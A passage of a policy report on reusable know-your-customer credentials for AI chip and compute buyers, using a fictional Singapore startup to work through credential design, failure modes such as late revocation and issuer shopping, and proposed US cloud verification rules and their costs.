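A company could build most of this with finished standards, though some useful parts are still drafts.

| Part | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| W3C data model 2.0 | Format for the facts | Final since 2025; version 2.1 in draft |
| SD-JWT | Withholding individual facts | Final |
| BBS signatures | Withholding facts and preventing matching | Candidate standard |
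| Bitstring Status List 1.0 | Revocation and suspension | Final |
| Confidence Method 1.0 | Recording which key the seller should test | Draft |
| Recognized Entities 1.0 | Signed list of approved issuers | Draft |
| OpenID presentation standard | Requesting and delivering credentials | Final since July 2025 |
| OpenID high-assurance profile | Stricter common settings | Final since December 2025 |
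| vLEI | Company identity and officers' roles | In use |
| EU business wallet | Company identity and documents | Bill under negotiation |

W3C's *First Public Working Draft* announced version 2.1 of the data model, which W3C staff member Herman (2026) dates to April 9. A designer can safely start with version 2.0, because the 2.1 draft may still change a lot.

The choice of format is harder. *OpenID4VC High Assurance Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Yasuda, Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2025) sets common rules for systems that need strong security, but it covers only the mobile driver's license format and SD-JWT VC, not the W3C's format. SD-JWT VC is simpler than the W3C's format and also uses SD-JWT. It can hold an ownership chart as a nested list, though less elegantly than the W3C's format can. For a system with only a few hundred customers, a ready-made security profile probably matters more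 than elegance.

Software for the OpenID standards is now fairly reliable. Sixteen organizations helped test it, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation completes digital identity conformance tests*. Pass rates were above 90% for presenting credentials and 87% for issuing them before the responsible group declared the tests ready in July 2026. A pass means that one company's wallet can exchange messages with another company's website, but it doesn't show that the ownership information in the credential is correct.

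The European Union may eventually provide the wallet. The European Commission proposed business wallets on November 19, 2025 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). A company could use one to prove its identity, store certificates, sign documents and delegate authority to its representatives (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*). Lawmakers voted for the plan in September (MLex, *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval*, 2026). Parliament and the Council were negotiating the bill on October 21, according to *Establishment of European Business Wallets* by BILL·legislative alert, an automated tracker with a disclaimer about possible errors.

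EU leaders wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. Even if they reach one, public bodies would have 24 months after the law takes effect to start accepting wallets, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes feedback period on regulation*. A data center in Norway or France should therefore not plan a chip purchase around the wallet. The wallet could eventually hold an ownership report like Pelita's, but someone will still have to investigate and write the report.

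### How long it should last

A long validity saves work but leaves more time for the owners to change. Some arithmetic shows how much. Suppose ownership changes at random, at an average rate of r times a year. The chance that a finding is out of date t years after the check is 1 − e^(−rt). If purchases are spread evenly over a validity period of T years, the average share of credentials that are out of date when customers use them is

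1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

With r = 0.1, or one change per company every ten years, the share is 4.8% for a credential that lasts a year and 0.4% for one that lasts a month. The rate of 0.1 is an assumption that may be about right for changes of parent company, but a startup like Merbau gets new shareholders whenever it raises money, which could be every year or two.

| Assumed changes per year | Valid for one month | Valid for three months | Valid for one year |
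|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 11.5% | 36.8% |

The rate in the bottom row is a fair guess for changes in a startup's exact shareholdings, but it is probably too low for changes in a data center's client list. At that rate, more than a third of one-year credentials would be wrong on average. The client list therefore belongs in a separate report that the data center commissions for each purchase.

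The formula also applies to public records. At a rate of 0.1, an LEI record that nobody has renewed for two years has an 18% chance of being out of date.

These averages assume that no one revokes a credential. If a strong duty to report let Pelita learn of 80% of ownership changes immediately and revoke those credentials, the rate of undetected changes would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. A one-year credential would then be out of date 1% of the time, the same as a credential valid for about a fifth as long (ten weeks) with no reporting.

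Neither the formula nor the reporting duty helps much against deliberate fraud. A smuggler could get a valid credential, sell the company to a Chinese buyer the next day and order chips the day after. A short validity period limits how long this works, which is a better argument for a one-month period than the difference between 4.8% and 0.4%.

At the $100,000 assumed earlier, a full search every month would cost Merbau $1.2 million a year. Pelita could instead do one full search a year and a short check in each of the other eleven months, rereading the registers and asking Merbau Holdings and the fund for signed statements. If each short check cost $2,000, the eleven would add $22,000 a year.

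A credential renewed every month can look current even when the issuer's last full check of the customer is old. Each renewal should therefore include the date of that check and the date by which the issuer must repeat it. Gaia-X similarly distinguishes how long a signature is valid from how long the data are valid.

### A sample credential for Merbau

Pelita's credential for Merbau might look like this in plain language. The software version would have the same contents with a label for each field.

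| Field | Entry | Evidence | Can Merbau withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Pelita Assurance, Singapore | Pelita's signature | No |
| Company | Merbau AI, Singapore, founded March 2024, with registration number and LEI | Company register, December 7, 2026 | No |
| Company key | Public key matching the secret key in Merbau's device | Test at Merbau's office, December 8 | No |
| Headquarters | Managers of Merbau AI and Merbau Holdings both work in Singapore | Office visit and board minutes, December 8 | No |
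| Direct owner | Merbau Holdings, 100% | Company register, December 7 | No |
| Owners of Merbau Holdings | Founder, Singapore, 58%; venture fund, Singapore, 24%; electronics company, Shenzhen, 18% | Share register, December 9 | Names only |
| Held from Macau and arms-embargoed countries | 30% in total: 18% by the Shenzhen company, 12% through the fund | Share register and letter from the fund, December 9 | No |
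| Other means of control | Shenzhen company appoints one of five directors; no vetoes or convertible loans found | Shareholder agreement, December 9 | No |
| Limits | Pelita did not trace the owners of the Hong Kong investor in the fund or look for secret holdings. It did not check clients, end use, site or source of money | | No |
| Issued and expires | December 10, 2026 to January 9, 2027 | | No |
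| Next full check due | December 9, 2027 | | No |
| Revocation | Position 20,417 in Pelita's status list | | No |
| Supporting file | Pelita keeps it for at least five years and gives it to the seller or BIS on request | Contract with Merbau | No |

A seller can confirm from this that Merbau is not a restricted company, and Merbau's data center can report the 30% under Note 3. The percentages will also be useful if the Affiliates Rule returns on January 10. Even if the Shenzhen company and the entire fund counted as listed, together they would hold 42%, below the 50% line.

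The credential deliberately contains no opinion on whether a sale needs a license. Merbau's orders need one whatever Pelita found about the owners.

When Merbau orders more chips and presents the current month's renewal, the credential replaces only the seller's ownership search. The seller still has to ask about everything specific to the order: each client's total chips, the end use, spare power at the site, the source of payment and the signer's authority. It should also ask whether anything has changed since Pelita's last check, then get the owners' names and screen them against that day's lists.

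### When an AI agent does the buying

A growing number of companies let AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence) make purchases. Griffin and colleagues report that Visa and Mastercard have processed payments started by agents since December 2025. Agents can also rent computing power, and the cloud provider then has to know whether the agent is acting for Merbau and within what limits.

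Merbau's signature matters here because only Merbau can delegate its authority, whereas its signature on its own ownership chart would be weak evidence. Griffin and colleagues consider three possible issuers for an agent's credentials: the cloud provider that runs the agent, an outside attestation service, and the company that uses it. They prefer the company, because the chain of authority then leads back to an identifiable business rather than to an account on a platform. The reasoning is sound, although GLEIF has an interest in this answer because it runs the system that identifies the business.

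The proposed Agent Mandate Credential, signed by an officer with a vLEI role, sets out what an agent may do, up to what amount, with which counterparties and for how long. For example, Merbau's chief financial officer might authorize an agent to rent up to 64 B200s from either of two named cloud providers until January 31. When the agent places an order, the provider follows the chain from the agent to the officer and from the officer to Merbau, checking that nobody has revoked any link and that the order is within the limits.

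The limits are hard to enforce because the mandate is fixed when the officer signs it, but the amount the agent has already used changes with every order. Each provider sees only its own orders, so the agent could rent 64 chips from each of the two and end up with 128. A bank keeps the running total for a payment card, but nobody does that here. Merbau could write a separate mandate for each provider, with 32 chips in each, or require every order to pass through its own server, which would keep the count and sign orders only up to the amount that remains.

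Agents also change when their developers retrain the model or connect new tools. Griffin and colleagues suggest keeping the agent's identifier stable and recording the period for which the company authorized a given configuration. But they leave open how to prove that the agent placing an order is running in the configuration the officer approved. One company they describe, Terminal 3, limits the damage by keeping credentials in separate secured hardware, where the AI model cannot reach them. The model can propose an order, but the hardware checks it against the company's rules before signing.

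None of this shows whom the compute is for. If the agent rents 64 chips to run a job for the Jakarta retailer, the provider is supplying 2.3 million TPP for a restricted company, even though Merbau's ownership credential and the agent's mandate are both valid. The provider therefore has to ask whom the compute is for in every order. It should also insist that a named person at Merbau takes responsibility for the answer, because in many countries software cannot legally act as a company's agent. Griffin and colleagues think an officer's advance authorization may be enough to keep a human responsible, but courts in each country will decide whether it is.

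The Agent Mandate Credential still has no defined format, and its designers have not settled whether one agent may pass its authority to another. A cloud provider that gets orders from agents today can take simpler steps, such as limiting the chips available to each company account, requiring a person to approve anything above that limit, and refusing to let an agent add a new end client without a signed statement from an officer.

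## How reuse makes credentials fail, and the remedies

Reusing a credential adds to the risks of an ordinary customer check because several sellers rely on the same findings, often weeks or months after the issuer made them. If Pelita, the fictional audit firm, makes a mistake about Merbau AI, that mistake can affect every seller to which Merbau presents the credential.

### One mistake, copied to every seller

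If three sellers each miss a bad customer 10% of the time and check independently, the customer has a 27.1% chance (1 − 0.9³) of being accepted by at least one and a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of being accepted by all three. If they all rely on one shared check with the same miss rate, the customer has a 10% chance of being accepted by all three and a 90% chance of being accepted by none. The expected number of acceptances is 0.3 in both cases.

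As in the earlier example of four sellers, the shared check is safer if the customer needs only one order, and makes no difference if harm is proportional to the number of chips. But if the customer needs all three orders, perhaps for a cluster big enough to train a leading model, the shared check is a hundred times worse.

Smuggling is probably closest to the proportional case, since each server that reaches China adds about as much compute as the last. So a shared check reduces smuggling only if it is better than the checks it replaces, or if it helps stop later sales.

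| Arrangement | At least one sale | All three sales | Expected sales |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three independent checks | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.300 |
| One shared check | 10% | 10% | 0.300 |
| One shared check that misses only 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.150 |
| One shared check, with a 50% chance of revocation after each sale | 10% | 2.5% | 0.175 |
| Three independent checks, where the first refusal stops all later sales | 10% | 0.1% | 0.111 |

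Halving the miss rate halves the expected sales, but the customer still gets all three orders 5% of the time. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would require a shared check that misses only one bad customer in a thousand, and people reading share registers can't be expected to be that accurate.

Revocation also helps. In the fourth row, there is an even chance after each sale that someone discovers the diversion in time for Pelita to revoke the credential before the next one. Expected sales are then 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.175. In the last row, the sellers take orders in turn and still make their own full checks, but warn each other as soon as one catches the customer. This gives the lowest expected sales in the table, though it saves no work. Much of the protection comes from sharing bad news, and a credential alone does not provide that.

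Separate checks are also less independent than assumed in the first row. Many sellers use commercial screening platforms, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a platform with incomplete or outdated data may miss sophisticated buyers. Two issuers that subscribe to the same database will tend to miss the same buyers.

Pelita would rarely notice its own mistake, because every seller has the same ownership chart and nobody disagrees with it. The first sign would likely be an inconsistency in an order, such as a payment from an owner who is not on the chart. To find errors sooner, an accreditor could have a second issuer repeat one check in ten, using other sources and without seeing the first result. If a check costs $100,000, as assumed earlier, this adds an average of $10,000 per credential. With 300 customers a year and few smugglers among them, thirty repeats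 would probably catch no smugglers, but they would show how often Pelita gets ownership percentages wrong.

### New owners and late revocation

A seller that makes its own check usually acts on it within days. A reused check may be months old, and the company it covers may have changed hands since. A short validity period limits the damage, as the expiry formula showed, but until the credential expires, only revocation can stop its use. The web's long record with revocation is evidence of how well it works.

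A website proves its identity with a certificate, issued by a firm called a certificate authority, that binds the site's domain name to a public key. If the owner gives up the name, someone else can register it while the old certificate is still valid. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) studied 675,000 of these leftover certificates over six months, with daily checks of whether servers still presented them. About 33,000 were for names that had been registered again. Of those, 11.6% were revoked, compared with 3.9% of the rest, so roughly 29,000 certificates for re-registered names were never revoked.

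A compute issuer such as Pelita should be better at revoking credentials than issuers of web certificates are. Web certificates are cheap and numerous, so few people bother to revoke them, while Pelita would have a few hundred customers and a contract with each. But the incentive to report a change of owner is just as weak, because the people who know about it gain nothing by reporting it.

Even a well-publicized emergency may not lead to quick revocation. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a bug in common encryption software that could expose a server's secret key. Three weeks later, more than 87% of the vulnerable certificates still had not been revoked (Zhang et al., 2014, cited in *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI*, 2024). A delay that long matters in chip sales because, in the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers allegedly reached China in about three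 weeks.

Revocation can take effect late because the issuer hasn't learned of the problem, because it hasn't decided what to do, or because a seller's software is using an old list. Sellers can fix the last of these by downloading the current list on the day of shipping. The delay in learning of a problem is probably the longest, and the issuer cannot count on the government to shorten it. Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, discusses a Commerce Department audit that found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

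Pelita can itself watch for signs of a new owner, such as a new director in the register, a new bank account, or a request to replace the company's key. Automatic alerts from company registers cost little but miss changes higher up the ownership chain. When Pelita does find a sign, it may hesitate to act, because Merbau is a paying client and could sue. The contract should therefore let Pelita suspend the credential before investigating. The accreditor could also have each issuer publish how many days it took to revoke a credential after each change of owner.

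Sellers that have already relied on the credential also need a warning, because a seller that shipped half an order last week can still hold back the other half. But the standard revocation list is designed to keep Pelita from learning which sellers look Merbau up, so Pelita doesn't know whom to warn. If sellers registered with Pelita, it could alert them the same day, but it would also learn who Merbau's suppliers are and when Merbau is buying. That loss of privacy seems justified for a $30 million order.

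### Lent credentials and stolen keys

Nobody can use a copy of Merbau's credential without Merbau's secret key. But a key that works at every seller is worth much more to a thief than a forged file that one seller accepts. At the October prices in China, fifty smuggled servers could bring in about $110 million, so a smuggler could afford a large bribe to someone at Merbau.

The usual sign of a stolen key is an order that the rest of the company knows nothing about. To catch such orders, the seller can phone a second director to confirm each large order, using a number the seller found independently. This delays the order when the director is traveling. If the order turns out to be false, Pelita revokes the credential and issues a new one for a new key.

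Lending is harder to detect because the presentation is entirely genuine. Merbau's own director signs the seller's request and answers the confirmation call. Merbau then passes the chips or rented capacity to someone else.

Reuse also lets a buyer make more purchases with a lent credential. If Merbau orders fifty servers from each of four sellers, it can show them all the same credential and the same one-megawatt lease. Each seller works out that fifty servers need about 0.7 megawatts plus cooling, and is satisfied. Together, the four orders need 2.8 megawatts, more than the site has. One remedy is for every order to include a signed statement of everything Merbau has bought or ordered for that site from anyone. Merbau could lie, but then it would have signed a false statement. A stronger remedy is for Pelita to record each order against the power available, although Pelita would then see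 all of Merbau's purchases.

If someone steals the issuer's key instead, they can create credentials for companies that the issuer never checked. In 2011, intruders took over the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July, but the public didn't learn of it until the end of August. Browser makers then stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, even the genuine ones, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Honest customers, among them parts of the Dutch government, had to replace their certificates quickly. A compute issuer should keep its case files on a separate system so that another issuer could review them and sign new credentials without repeating every check.

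According to *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024), certificate authorities may generally certify any domain name. A website is therefore exposed to the weakest authority that browsers trust, even if it has never dealt with that authority. CAA is a safeguard that lets a domain's owner publish a list of the authorities that may issue certificates for it. The paper tests more than 4.6 million certificates against these lists and argues that flaws in CAA's concept and operation undermine it. The authority itself is supposed to check the list before issuing a certificate, so CAA prevents honest mistakes but does not stop an intruder who controls the authority.

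For compute, the seller should run this test. An accreditor's register could list Pelita as Merbau's issuer, and the seller's software would then reject a credential for Merbau signed by anyone else. This takes very little effort, but the accreditor has to verify every request to change issuers, or a thief would change the entry. The web also has public logs of certificates, where domain owners can spot ones they never requested. A public log of compute credentials would let competitors see who was preparing to buy chips, so each customer should be able to see only its own entries.

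### Customers who choose the easiest issuer

A lenient issuer can do more damage than a lenient seller, because every seller that trusts the issuer accepts its credentials. Suppose there are three issuers, each of which independently misses a bad customer 10% of the time. A bad customer that applies to all three has a 27.1% chance of getting at least one credential, which it can then use at all three sellers. Expected sales rise from 0.3 to 0.81, which is worse than either of the first two rows in the table, because the customer needs to succeed only once in three tries. Three applications at $100,000 each would be a small expense for a smuggler.

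Competition may also make issuers less strict. *Contagious Deregulation* (Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu, 2024) studies US federal grants to nonprofits, which total about $900 billion a year. Grants above a certain size need an audit, and the recipient chooses the auditor. A reform raised this threshold, exempting nearly 10% of grants. The researchers compared auditors that had clients below the new threshold with auditors that did not. After the reform, the affected auditors struggled to keep clients and almost stopped issuing negative audits for those that remained.

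Auditors who are short of work presumably avoid upsetting clients. Issuers of compute credentials would risk doing the same from the start, because they may have only a few hundred customers to share among them.

It matters who hires the checker. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compares four ways a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers, and finds that the brand's own employees recorded more violations. This is not a good argument for letting chip sellers check their own customers, because a chip seller earns money if the customer passes, while the clothing brand risks its reputation if a factory is bad.

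*Monitoring the Monitors* finds that ongoing relationships between auditors and factories influence what the auditors report. A rule could require customers to change issuers every few years, but each new issuer would have to repeat the full ownership search.

An accreditor can look for issuers that almost never refuse anyone, and for customers that change issuers shortly before a large order. The best remedy is probably a shared record in which every issuer reports each application it receives, including those the customer withdrew, so Pelita would know if Merbau had already tried elsewhere. The accreditor could also assign issuers to customers, which would stop customers from shopping around and remove any pressure on issuers to be fast or cheap.

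*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would keep auditors competing for clients but put BIS in charge. BIS could penalize any auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could start the program in two to five months and that running it effectively would take six to 14 employees. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, that is $1.2 million to $2.8 million a year, or about $4,000 to $9,300 for each of 300 customers. This is affordable compared with a $100,000 check, but the penalties will deter lenient auditors only if BIS inspects enough of their work to find the bad checks.

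### Sellers who stop asking

The credential covers only who owns Merbau, but a row of passed signature checks looks like a complete approval. A compliance officer with a shipping deadline will therefore be tempted to skip the questions about the order.

A signature can also make weak evidence look strong. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) describes end-use certificates and letters of assurance as essentially self-representations, and people who plan to divert goods will not admit it. Pelita's credential for Merbau relies partly on a letter from the venture fund about its investors. Pelita verified that the fund sent the letter, but a hurried reader may think Pelita also verified its contents. The credential should therefore label statements by the customer and its owners separately from facts the issuer confirmed through other sources.

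Even a fairly weak check is valuable when it uses different evidence. In the earlier example, the shared check misses 10% of bad customers. If each of the three sellers also asks questions about the order that catch 30% of the bad customers who got through, and the first catch leads to immediate revocation, expected sales are 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343), or about 0.15. If the sellers drop those questions, the figure roughly doubles to 0.3.

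A compliance manager can detect the problem by counting how many orders with a valid credential led staff to ask further questions. If the number falls close to zero, they have probably stopped checking those orders. An accreditor could also send test orders, such as a request for fifty servers from a fictional company with a valid credential and a lease for 200 kilowatts.

The simplest remedy is order software that will not release a shipment until a named officer has entered the payer, each client's chips and the spare power at the site. Someone can still type "OK" in every box, so a manager has to read a sample of the entries. If this takes two days, Merbau loses about $41,000 on a $30 million order, or 0.14% of the price, at the depreciation rate assumed earlier.

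### A wrongful refusal that follows the customer

Honest customers sometimes fail checks. Merbau could fail because it is young, shares its registered address with several hundred companies, and might have a director whose name resembles one on the Entity List. If three sellers each wrongly refuse 5% of honest customers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse Merbau is 0.0125%. If all three rely on Pelita instead, and Pelita has the same error rate, the chance is 5%, or 400 times as high.

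Sharing warnings has a similar drawback. In the last row of the table, the first refusal stops every later sale. If each of three checks wrongly refuses 5% of honest customers, an honest customer has a 14.3% chance of being blocked. The arrangement that stops the most smuggling therefore also blocks the most honest buyers, unless they have a quick way to correct mistakes.

If Merbau is refused and takes six weeks to clear its name, the fifty servers lose about $860,000 in value in the meantime. A cloud provider might also cut off Merbau's running jobs as soon as Pelita suspends its credential. An issuer should suspect that it is refusing too many people if second reviews often overturn its decisions, or if most of the people it refuses have surnames from one country.

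Merbau should get the reason in writing and a second review within, say, ten days. The second review gives Merbau another try, but it is compatible with the remedy for issuer shopping if the second reviewer has the first issuer's file and must explain any different conclusion. A smuggler could use the written reason to prepare a better forgery, so the issuer should name the fact in dispute ("the lease does not cover this much power") but not reveal how it found out.

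Shared records of refusals should contain facts and dates rather than verdicts. Merbau can correct "The lease allowed 200 kilowatts on March 3" with a new lease, but "high risk" could stay on its record for years. It would be better to fund reviews from every customer's fee than to charge the issuer whenever it loses, which would give it a reason not to refuse anyone. If 5% of customers needed a second check at $100,000 each, that would add $5,000 to the price of every credential.

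### Splitting use between two data centers

A customer can also avoid a limit without deceiving anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can divide its computing among several providers or countries. A customer that has passed every check can do the same.

Suppose Merbau's founder sells his 58% to the Shenzhen company, and the sale makes Merbau a restricted company. Merbau then rents its 400 B200s instead of buying them, taking 200 from each of two unrelated data centers, each with many other clients. At 36,000 TPP per chip, it has 7.2 million TPP at each site, below the 12 million threshold in section 744.24, but 14.4 million in total.

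Pelita has issued a new credential that correctly names the Shenzhen parent, and Merbau shows it to both operators. Each operator counts 7.2 million TPP for a restricted company, which does not by itself require it to apply for a license. The credential works as intended but does not change this, because it doesn't include how much Merbau rents. Merbau could keep adding sites this way, renting up to 333 B200s at each.

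The rule counts linked data centers together, but it is unclear whether two sites count as linked if only the tenant connects them, and neither operator would necessarily see the connection. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. That is sensible legal advice, but it means fewer sites will be counted together.

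Splitting does reduce what Merbau can do with the chips, because training one large model across two distant sites is difficult. Running a finished model is still easy, since each site can serve half the users. Splitting also makes the use harder to identify. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has recognized AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but it does worse when a customer distributes the training across providers.

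The operators would have to share records to find the 14.4 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform on which cloud providers exchange information, much as banks do to detect fraud. Each record would need to list the client's ultimate parent, the type and number of chips, the site, and the start and end dates. Credentials would help because the records of two Merbau subsidiaries with different names would show the same parent. Without that common identifier, the platform would total each subsidiary separately.

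These records would be commercially sensitive. A competitor that saw them could learn who an operator's largest clients are, when their contracts end and how fast they are growing. It might guess that an AI developer was about to train a new model. Replacing the parent's name with a code calculated from its LEI would not hide much, because LEIs are public and anyone could calculate the codes for all of them.

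A safer design would send the records to an independent clearinghouse that alerted operators only when a client's total passed 12 million TPP. Even then, an operator that supplied 7.2 million and received an alert would know that its competitors supplied the same client with more than 4.8 million, or at least 134 B200s. The clearinghouse would also hold a nearly complete record of who rents AI compute and where, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

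Operators also have little reason to join voluntarily. Under the current rule, an alert about two unlinked data centers does not mean that either needs a license, though it might prompt the operators to ask whether Merbau has connected the sites. Joining would expose their client lists to calculate a total that section 744.24 does not use.

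## Proposed know-your-customer regimes for compute and how to evaluate them

Cloud providers have little reason to share client records voluntarily, so a government that wants those records will probably have to require them. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government make cloud providers check their largest AI customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which would require identity checks on all foreign customers of American clouds. Two months later, Heim and colleagues argued that providers should also help enforce rules on what AI developers do. In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* added a plan for auditing how much compute each customer has used.

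| | 2023 scheme | 2024 proposed rule | Wider provider duties (2024) | Usage audits (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | US clouds with enough chips to train a leading model | US companies that rent out computing of any kind, and their resellers | Clouds, and AI companies with their own data centers, ideally worldwide | Clouds, especially foreign ones that buy US chips |
| Customers | Anyone near the threshold | Foreign customers | Developers of leading models | Heavy users in high-risk countries |
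| Threshold | Compute used to train GPT-4 | None for identity checks; a later one for training reports | Compute used for leading models | Left open |
| Information | Company papers, owners, purpose, compute used | Name, address, payment, contact details, IP addresses | Identity, type of job, compute used | Allocation logs, bills, usage data |
| Reports to government | High-risk customers | Yearly certificate and foreign training runs | Whatever the law requires | Compute per customer, twice a year |
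| Enforcement | New Commerce Department unit | Commerce Department, with civil and criminal penalties | Regulators, with providers cutting customers off | BIS, perhaps with accredited auditors |

### A rule for hackers and a scheme for AI developers

The 2024 proposal is so broad because it began as a measure against hackers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to deal with foreigners who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can identify them. President Biden added AI training in an October 2023 order. The resulting proposal covers free trials, web storage and proxy services as well as AI chips. Both a blogger in Brazil renting a $5 server and a company renting 10,000 GPUs would need an identity check.

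An American customer would not be checked unless the account had a foreign beneficial owner. Egan and Heim would check Americans too, because their main concern is dangerous models, which American companies can also build. Heim and colleagues also want to include domestic customers, but they leave out services that only give access to a ready-made model.

Foreign resellers would need identification programs that meet the same standard as the American provider's. A provider would have to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller had no such program. The provider's own foreign subsidiaries would not count as American providers, so a customer in Frankfurt might avoid the check by signing with an American cloud's Irish subsidiary, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

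### Total compute and available compute

Egan and Heim measure a customer's compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. They suggest setting the initial threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Cloud providers can calculate a customer's total from their billing records. A provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that crossed it without completing the know-your-customer check.

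*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* has the same calculation as a formula:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 334 Nvidia B200s, just enough to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold in section 744.24. Each B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed, the customer uses about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the customer would take about 770 days to use that much. If the customer is a restricted company, the data center immediately needs a license for its next purchase of chips, but Egan and Heim's scheme would not cover the customer for about two years.

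The two thresholds differ so much because TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, and FLOP measures how much computing it has done. A usage audit that reports only FLOP therefore can't show whether a data center is within the export threshold. A client with 800 idle H100s has used almost no compute but has access to 12.7 million TPP. An auditor should also record the largest number of chips each client could use at once, which is in the same allocation logs.

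When providers cannot measure utilization, the paper suggests that they assume a standard figure or estimate it from power consumption. If a provider assumes 40% and the true figure is 20%, its estimate of the compute used will be twice the actual amount. The provider then adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours billed. This catches mistakes, but a provider that wanted to hide a client could leave that client out of both records. An auditor would have a better chance of finding the client by comparing all reported use with the site's electricity consumption.

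### What providers would report

Under the 2024 proposal, providers would keep records on foreign customers for two years after an account closed or was last used. Investigators could ask for these records, but the Commerce Department would not receive a list of foreign customers. Once a year, each provider would certify that its program was up to date and report how often it had failed to verify a customer. It would also have to report any training run by a foreign customer for a large model that could assist hackers, and identify the customer.

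Under the Department's proposal, each provider could choose how to verify customers, as long as its methods gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Providers would also need a procedure for honest customers who failed verification. The Department rejected mandatory collection of national identity numbers as too burdensome, and asked whether providers should be able to accept digital identification. American resellers could adopt the identification program of the cloud provider they buy from. Because providers could choose their methods, a verified credential would fit the proposal fairly easily.

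Egan and Heim want providers to report customers that match a high-risk profile. The signs include directors who work at research institutions in a country of concern, unclear funding, and requests for much more compute than leading models use. Some of these signs would also fit honest companies. For example, a Singapore startup with a Chinese-born professor on its board could be reported to the government, so the scheme would need a way to correct mistaken reports.

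Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding. They want providers to protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and sometimes cut customers off. Providers could enforce a rule against unlicensed training runs, but not rules about training data or testing for dangerous abilities, because they cannot normally see a customer's code or data.

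### The 2024 proposal's legal status

The Commerce Department took comments until April 29, 2024, and has apparently never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the specific mandate for the training reports and for the duties on foreign resellers. The January 2021 order is a separate basis for checking foreign customers' identities, so the Department could probably still finalize that part of the rule, but it would need other authority for the training reports.

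The final rule would have exempted providers with an approved program for preventing abuse of their services. A provider would describe its program in a written request, and the Secretary of Commerce would decide after consulting the Defense Department, the Attorney General, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. An exempt provider would still have to notify the Commerce Department every year that it was keeping up its security practices.

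An exemption like this makes sense for hacking, because a provider that quickly detects and stops attacks has dealt with much of the problem. It makes less sense for export controls, because a provider with excellent security can still rent 1,000 H100s to a company whose parent is in Shenzhen.

### What the proposed rule would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the proposal would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be of much use. The lower figure covers 25 core providers, 20 of which would have to set up a program. It assumes that each of those 20 opens 100 affected accounts a year, which means only 2,000 checks for the whole American cloud industry. The higher figure adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the Bureau acknowledges that most probably do not resell cloud services.

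The cost of each check is a more useful measure. The Bureau expects an operations manager to spend 20 minutes on each new account, which costs $39, so checking a million new foreign accounts would cost $39 million. Twenty minutes may be enough to check a person with a passport, but nobody could trace the owners of a company like Merbau in that time.

In both estimates, updating the written programs costs slightly more than checking the customers. Small providers would feel this most, because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. On the Bureau's lower figures, one yearly update costs $4,872 and the yearly certificate $1,729, a total of $6,601 before the provider checks anyone. The yearly cost per new account would then be:

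| New accounts to check per year | Yearly cost | Cost per account |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | $6,990 | $699 |
| 100 | $10,495 | $105 |
| 1,000 | $45,541 | $46 |

These figures exclude the one-time cost of reading the rule and writing the program, which the Bureau estimates at $11,246 per company. A company with foreign resellers would pay another $15,730 to teach them the requirements.

The Bureau's estimate of its own costs appears to contain a mistake. The Bureau expects 500 notifications, each requiring two employees to work ten hours at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the Bureau gives a total of $409,200. It could not put a dollar value on the benefits, so readers cannot tell from its figures whether the rule would be worth its cost.

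### Objections to these regimes

In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department described the 21 comments it had received on an earlier notice from September 2021. Most commenters worried about cost. Some thought hackers could get around any identity check, while others wanted the rule to cover as many services as possible. The comments came two years before Biden's AI order, so they do not address training reports.

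#### Privacy and surveillance

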